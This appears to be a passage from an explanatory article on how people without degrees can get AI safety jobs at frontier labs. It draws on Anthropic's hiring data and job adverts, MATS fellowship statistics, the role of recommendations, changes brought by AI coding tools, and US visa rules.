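People on both sides can accept every fact about Olah, Brown and Olsson and still disagree about the next applicant's chances. Those chances depend on how labs treat people without degrees, how many applicants succeed, and whether labs still want new engineers when AI can write much of the code. For people outside the United States, they also depend on immigration law.

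### Degrees among Anthropic's staff

About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, and about half had no previous machine learning experience, according to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, as of late November 2026. Anthropic adds that "plenty of brilliant colleagues never went to college".

The company hires many people without a doctorate. It gives no number for those without a degree, and "plenty" could mean a dozen people or several hundred. The figures also cover all technical staff, and the share with PhDs may differ in safety roles.

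A PhD may still improve an applicant's chances at a lab where half the new staff don't have one. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them with PhDs, and the lab hires 10 people with a PhD and 10 without. It has then hired 10% of the PhD holders and 1.1% of everyone else, so it was nine times as likely to hire an applicant with a PhD as one without.

The relative hiring rate of applicants with and without PhDs depends heavily on the mix of applicants. If half the hires have PhDs, the hiring rate for PhD holders relative to other applicants is the number of applicants without a PhD divided by the number with one.

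| Share of applicants with a PhD | Share of hires with a PhD | Hiring rate for PhD holders, relative to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 9 times as high |
| 25% | 50% | 3 times as high |
| 50% | 50% | The same |
| 75% | 50% | One third as high |

Anthropic doesn't publish the share of its applicants who have PhDs, so outsiders can't tell which row is most accurate. Even a ninefold difference would not show that the degree itself was responsible. PhD holders have usually written papers and spent years working under an experienced researcher, and a lab might be just as keen to hire someone who had done both elsewhere. Nanda, for example, had done some of this in internships.

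### What Anthropic asks for in job adverts

In a December 2024 advert for engineers, Anthropic said candidates did not need formal credentials or experience in machine learning research. But it wanted at least five years in industry, which Olah could not have had when he started at Google Brain.

By July 2026, Anthropic's minimum for full-time jobs was a bachelor's degree or "an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience", according to a job posting (Anthropic, 2026). The apparent tightening may be mostly a change in wording, because a December 2025 advert for a safety role, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, includes both rules: candidates "need not have" formal credentials, but they must have a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Most likely, a degree is the usual way to meet the minimum and relevant work is another.

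The alignment advert was demanding in other ways. Anthropic wanted significant engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety research. On the application form, candidates had to link to their most relevant piece of work and suggest three projects they would like to do there. On its careers page, Anthropic also tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé.

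Anthropic's January 2026 listing for *Research Engineer, Pre-training* included a master's or PhD among the qualifications, although the general minimum on the same page was a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. The listing also encouraged people to apply if they did not meet every qualification, so it is hard to say how firm the requirement was. This was not a safety role, but neither were Brown's and Olsson's first lab jobs. Someone who hopes to enter through general AI work and move to safety later may face stricter degree requirements for their first job.

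These are all Anthropic's rules, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may set different ones.

### The odds of getting into MATS

Many people now try to enter the field through a fellowship, which pays them to do research for a few months under an experienced researcher. Fellowships come closest to providing the missing base rate, because at least one of them counts the applicants it rejects.

MATS, a large AI safety fellowship with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several nonprofits, says it accepts about 4–7% of applicants. In summer 2026 it had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, its unsigned analysis of its application data.

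MATS first used a language model to remove the roughly 10% of applicants who clearly fell short. It scored the others with AI-graded rubrics, and 804 people reached the stage of applying to particular mentors. The mentors assessed 519 of them further, usually with an interview or a test, and ranked 189 they would consider. Two thirds of those got an offer, and the rest went on a waiting list.

MATS scored applicants who wanted to do experimental research 50% on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. It also multiplied the research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how close the person's experience was to the projects they wanted, so an 8 from a distant field would count as 4.8. The formula had no separate points for a degree, though several years of PhD research would presumably raise the research score.

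In January 2026, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that about 20% of MATS fellows have no bachelor's degree and about 15% have a PhD. He described the 20% as undergraduates, though he thought some might never have applied to university. So most fellows without a degree are probably studying for one, unlike Olah.

MATS gives no acceptance rate by degree, so comparing these figures with the applicant pool can't settle whether a doctorate affected an applicant's chances. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 20–28% of applicants in the four cohorts before summer 2026 had a doctoral level of education and 2% had not been to college. At face value, the comparison suggests that MATS was less likely to accept people with doctorates than people without. But the doctoral group may include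 students who have not finished, while Kidd was counting completed PhDs.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examines whether education predicts how well fellows do once they arrive. It compares the applications of 55 to 67 fellows in each of three cohorts with their mentors' later ratings. Nothing in the applications, including education, was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. Together, the features explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the last.

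This mildly supports the view that employers learn little from a degree. However, the comparison covers only people MATS had accepted. Anyone who got in without much education had to impress the selectors in some other way, so fellows with and without degrees could be equally good even if applicants with and without degrees were not.

### From a fellowship to a lab

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but this includes many jobs outside labs. In an earlier recruitment notice, MATS mentioned more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations, including nonprofits, a think tank and a British government institute. MATS doesn't report how many of them work at the labs, or what jobs alumni without a PhD found.

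In an older survey, from 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni, 46% of those who had been through its first four programmes. The highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 40% of them, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. About half were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS (2026) warns that a more recent alumni survey overrepresents people who have done well, because answering was optional.

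One respondent in 2024 had been applying for safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt whether it was worthwhile. This person had already passed a selection process that most applicants fail.

Anthropic runs a similar programme, the Anthropic Fellows Program, which lasts four months and does not require a PhD, earlier machine learning experience or published papers. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts then joined the company full time to work on safety. In its July 2026 posting, it said that 25–50% of fellows received a full-time offer, depending on the cohort.

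A one-in-three chance of a job at a frontier lab is high for a programme with no degree requirement. But Anthropic does not say how many people applied or what qualifications the fellows had. If it accepted 5% of applicants, which is only a guess based on MATS, then 1,000 applications would lead to 50 fellowships and about 18 jobs, so fewer than 2% of applicants would reach Anthropic this way. Some of the others would get in by another route or on a later attempt, and MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

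### Recommendations

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits and other organisations. They learned most about a candidate by working with them directly, or from a trusted colleague who had. This counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

The interviewees' organisations had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they wanted recruits who could soon work alone. A bad hire was also expensive. This explains how talented people can struggle to find work while employers complain that they can't fill jobs.

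This finding is good news for people without degrees, because employers value a colleague's recommendation more than a degree, but bad news for someone who has built an excellent portfolio at home and knows nobody in the field. Olsson got a trial project through a slight acquaintance with Brockman. A fellowship now gives people a similar chance to be useful to somebody whose opinion a lab trusts. MATS supplies such recommendations, so it has some interest in reporting that they matter, but the finding fits how Olah, Brown and Olsson got in.

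The same interviews suggest that it is still common for people to move into safety from other jobs inside a lab. Labs distinguish between safety research and the engineering work of building its results into products. They rely heavily on current employees, who know the company's systems, for the engineering. An outsider from a fellowship has a better chance at the research jobs.

Kidd's programme, MATS, accepts undergraduates, but his view of education is fairly traditional. He told Cognitive Revolution that people with earlier research experience do much better at MATS on average, and that staying in academia through a PhD is a strong option for many. He described Olah and Nanda as prodigies, and said that with such people his job is mainly to get out of their way.

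### Portfolios when AI writes the code

Olsson's 200 hours of practice prepared people for a job in which they wrote and debugged most of the code themselves. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS that the way they work had "completely changed" in three years. Teams are moving towards using AI agents that can build an entire software feature on their own.

A reimplementation is much weaker evidence of a candidate's skill than it was in 2018. An AI agent can probably do a lot of the work that took Ziegler six weeks, and an employer who sees only the finished program can't tell who did the difficult parts. Writing an algorithm by hand may still be a good way to learn.

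Employers disagree about whether applicants may use AI during hiring. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that some companies let candidates use AI in coding interviews because they will use it constantly in the job. At the time, MATS was still checking its standard coding tests for AI use. Anthropic's December 2025 alignment advert asked people not to use AI assistants during the application process, though the company encourages staff to use them at work. For now, applicants need to be able to write code without AI.

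Scores on a standard coding test may be a poor guide to how well someone will do once admitted. MATS (2026) found that they predicted who got in, with a randomly chosen successful applicant outscoring a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. Among the fellows, though, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Part of the reason may be that people with low scores had mostly been screened out already, but the analysis still recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

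Nanda sets applicants to his MATS group a task that is closer to research. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that they spend about ten hours on an interpretability problem, using AI if they like, and present something interesting they have found. A good result on this sort of test still depends on the applicant, who has to choose what to look at and decide whether to believe the answer.

MATS concluded from its interviews that judgement of this kind, which Olah calls taste, is perhaps the most important skill for technical safety jobs and the hardest to develop. It includes spotting promising research directions, keeping a project to a sensible size and deciding what to do first without constant guidance. A portfolio probably helps most when it shows these abilities. A short write-up of an unexpected result, including the explanations its author tested and rejected, may now impress a lab more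 than a faithful copy of a known algorithm.

The outlook is worse for beginners than for experienced engineers. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools because they notice and correct badly designed code. They said junior engineers often accept the tool's code, which somebody later has to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. If so, newcomers will have fewer of the simple jobs in which engineers used to develop that judgement.

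Kidd thought young people had one advantage, because the tools are too new for anyone to have decades of experience with them. He said safety organisations still most wanted people who could run experiments, but he expected that in a year or two they would most want managers and others who help research teams grow. That forecast may be wrong. When a reader asked how well an earlier MATS report, from 2024, had held up, the interview study's author replied that MATS had not specifically checked.

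Engineers can still get in. In late November 2026, Anthropic was advising people with an engineering background to apply as engineers. It said they would do better in the interviews and have as much influence on the company's direction as anyone else. It also said that its engineers do a lot of research and are often first authors on its papers.

### Visas

A lab can waive its own degree requirement, but not the government's requirement for a work visa. The United States has long reserved the H-1B, its main visa for skilled workers, for jobs that normally need at least a bachelor's degree, and the worker must have a relevant degree or the equivalent. Immigration officials can count three years of skilled work as one year of university, so a person who never went would need about 12 years of work to replace a four-year degree. A lab that accepts "equivalent experience" may require far less.

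Olah's "extraordinary ability" visa was presumably an O-1, which has no degree requirement. A scientist can qualify with a major international prize or with at least three of eight other kinds of evidence, such as scholarly articles, lesser awards, press coverage and judging other people's work. A portfolio can help, but excellent code that only one employer has seen won't help much, because most of these kinds of evidence depend on recognition by others.

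Anthropic sponsors visas and green cards for eligible roles and keeps an immigration lawyer. However, it warns in its pretraining job advert that it cannot get a visa for every role and candidate.

Anthropic's fellowship is less open to foreigners. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada and must be in that country during the programme. A British applicant without a degree could do the fellowship in London, while an equally good one in India might be unable to take part. MATS does cover a J-1 exchange visitor visa for fellows who need one.

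Immigration rules may be one reason why PhDs are so common among the foreign researchers at American labs. Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes US frontier AI firms as strikingly dependent on foreign talent with PhDs. When Meta started its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, it hired 11 leading AI scientists. All were immigrants, and almost all had PhDs from the United States. Doctoral study had brought them into the country before a lab needed to hire them, which a portfolio can't do.
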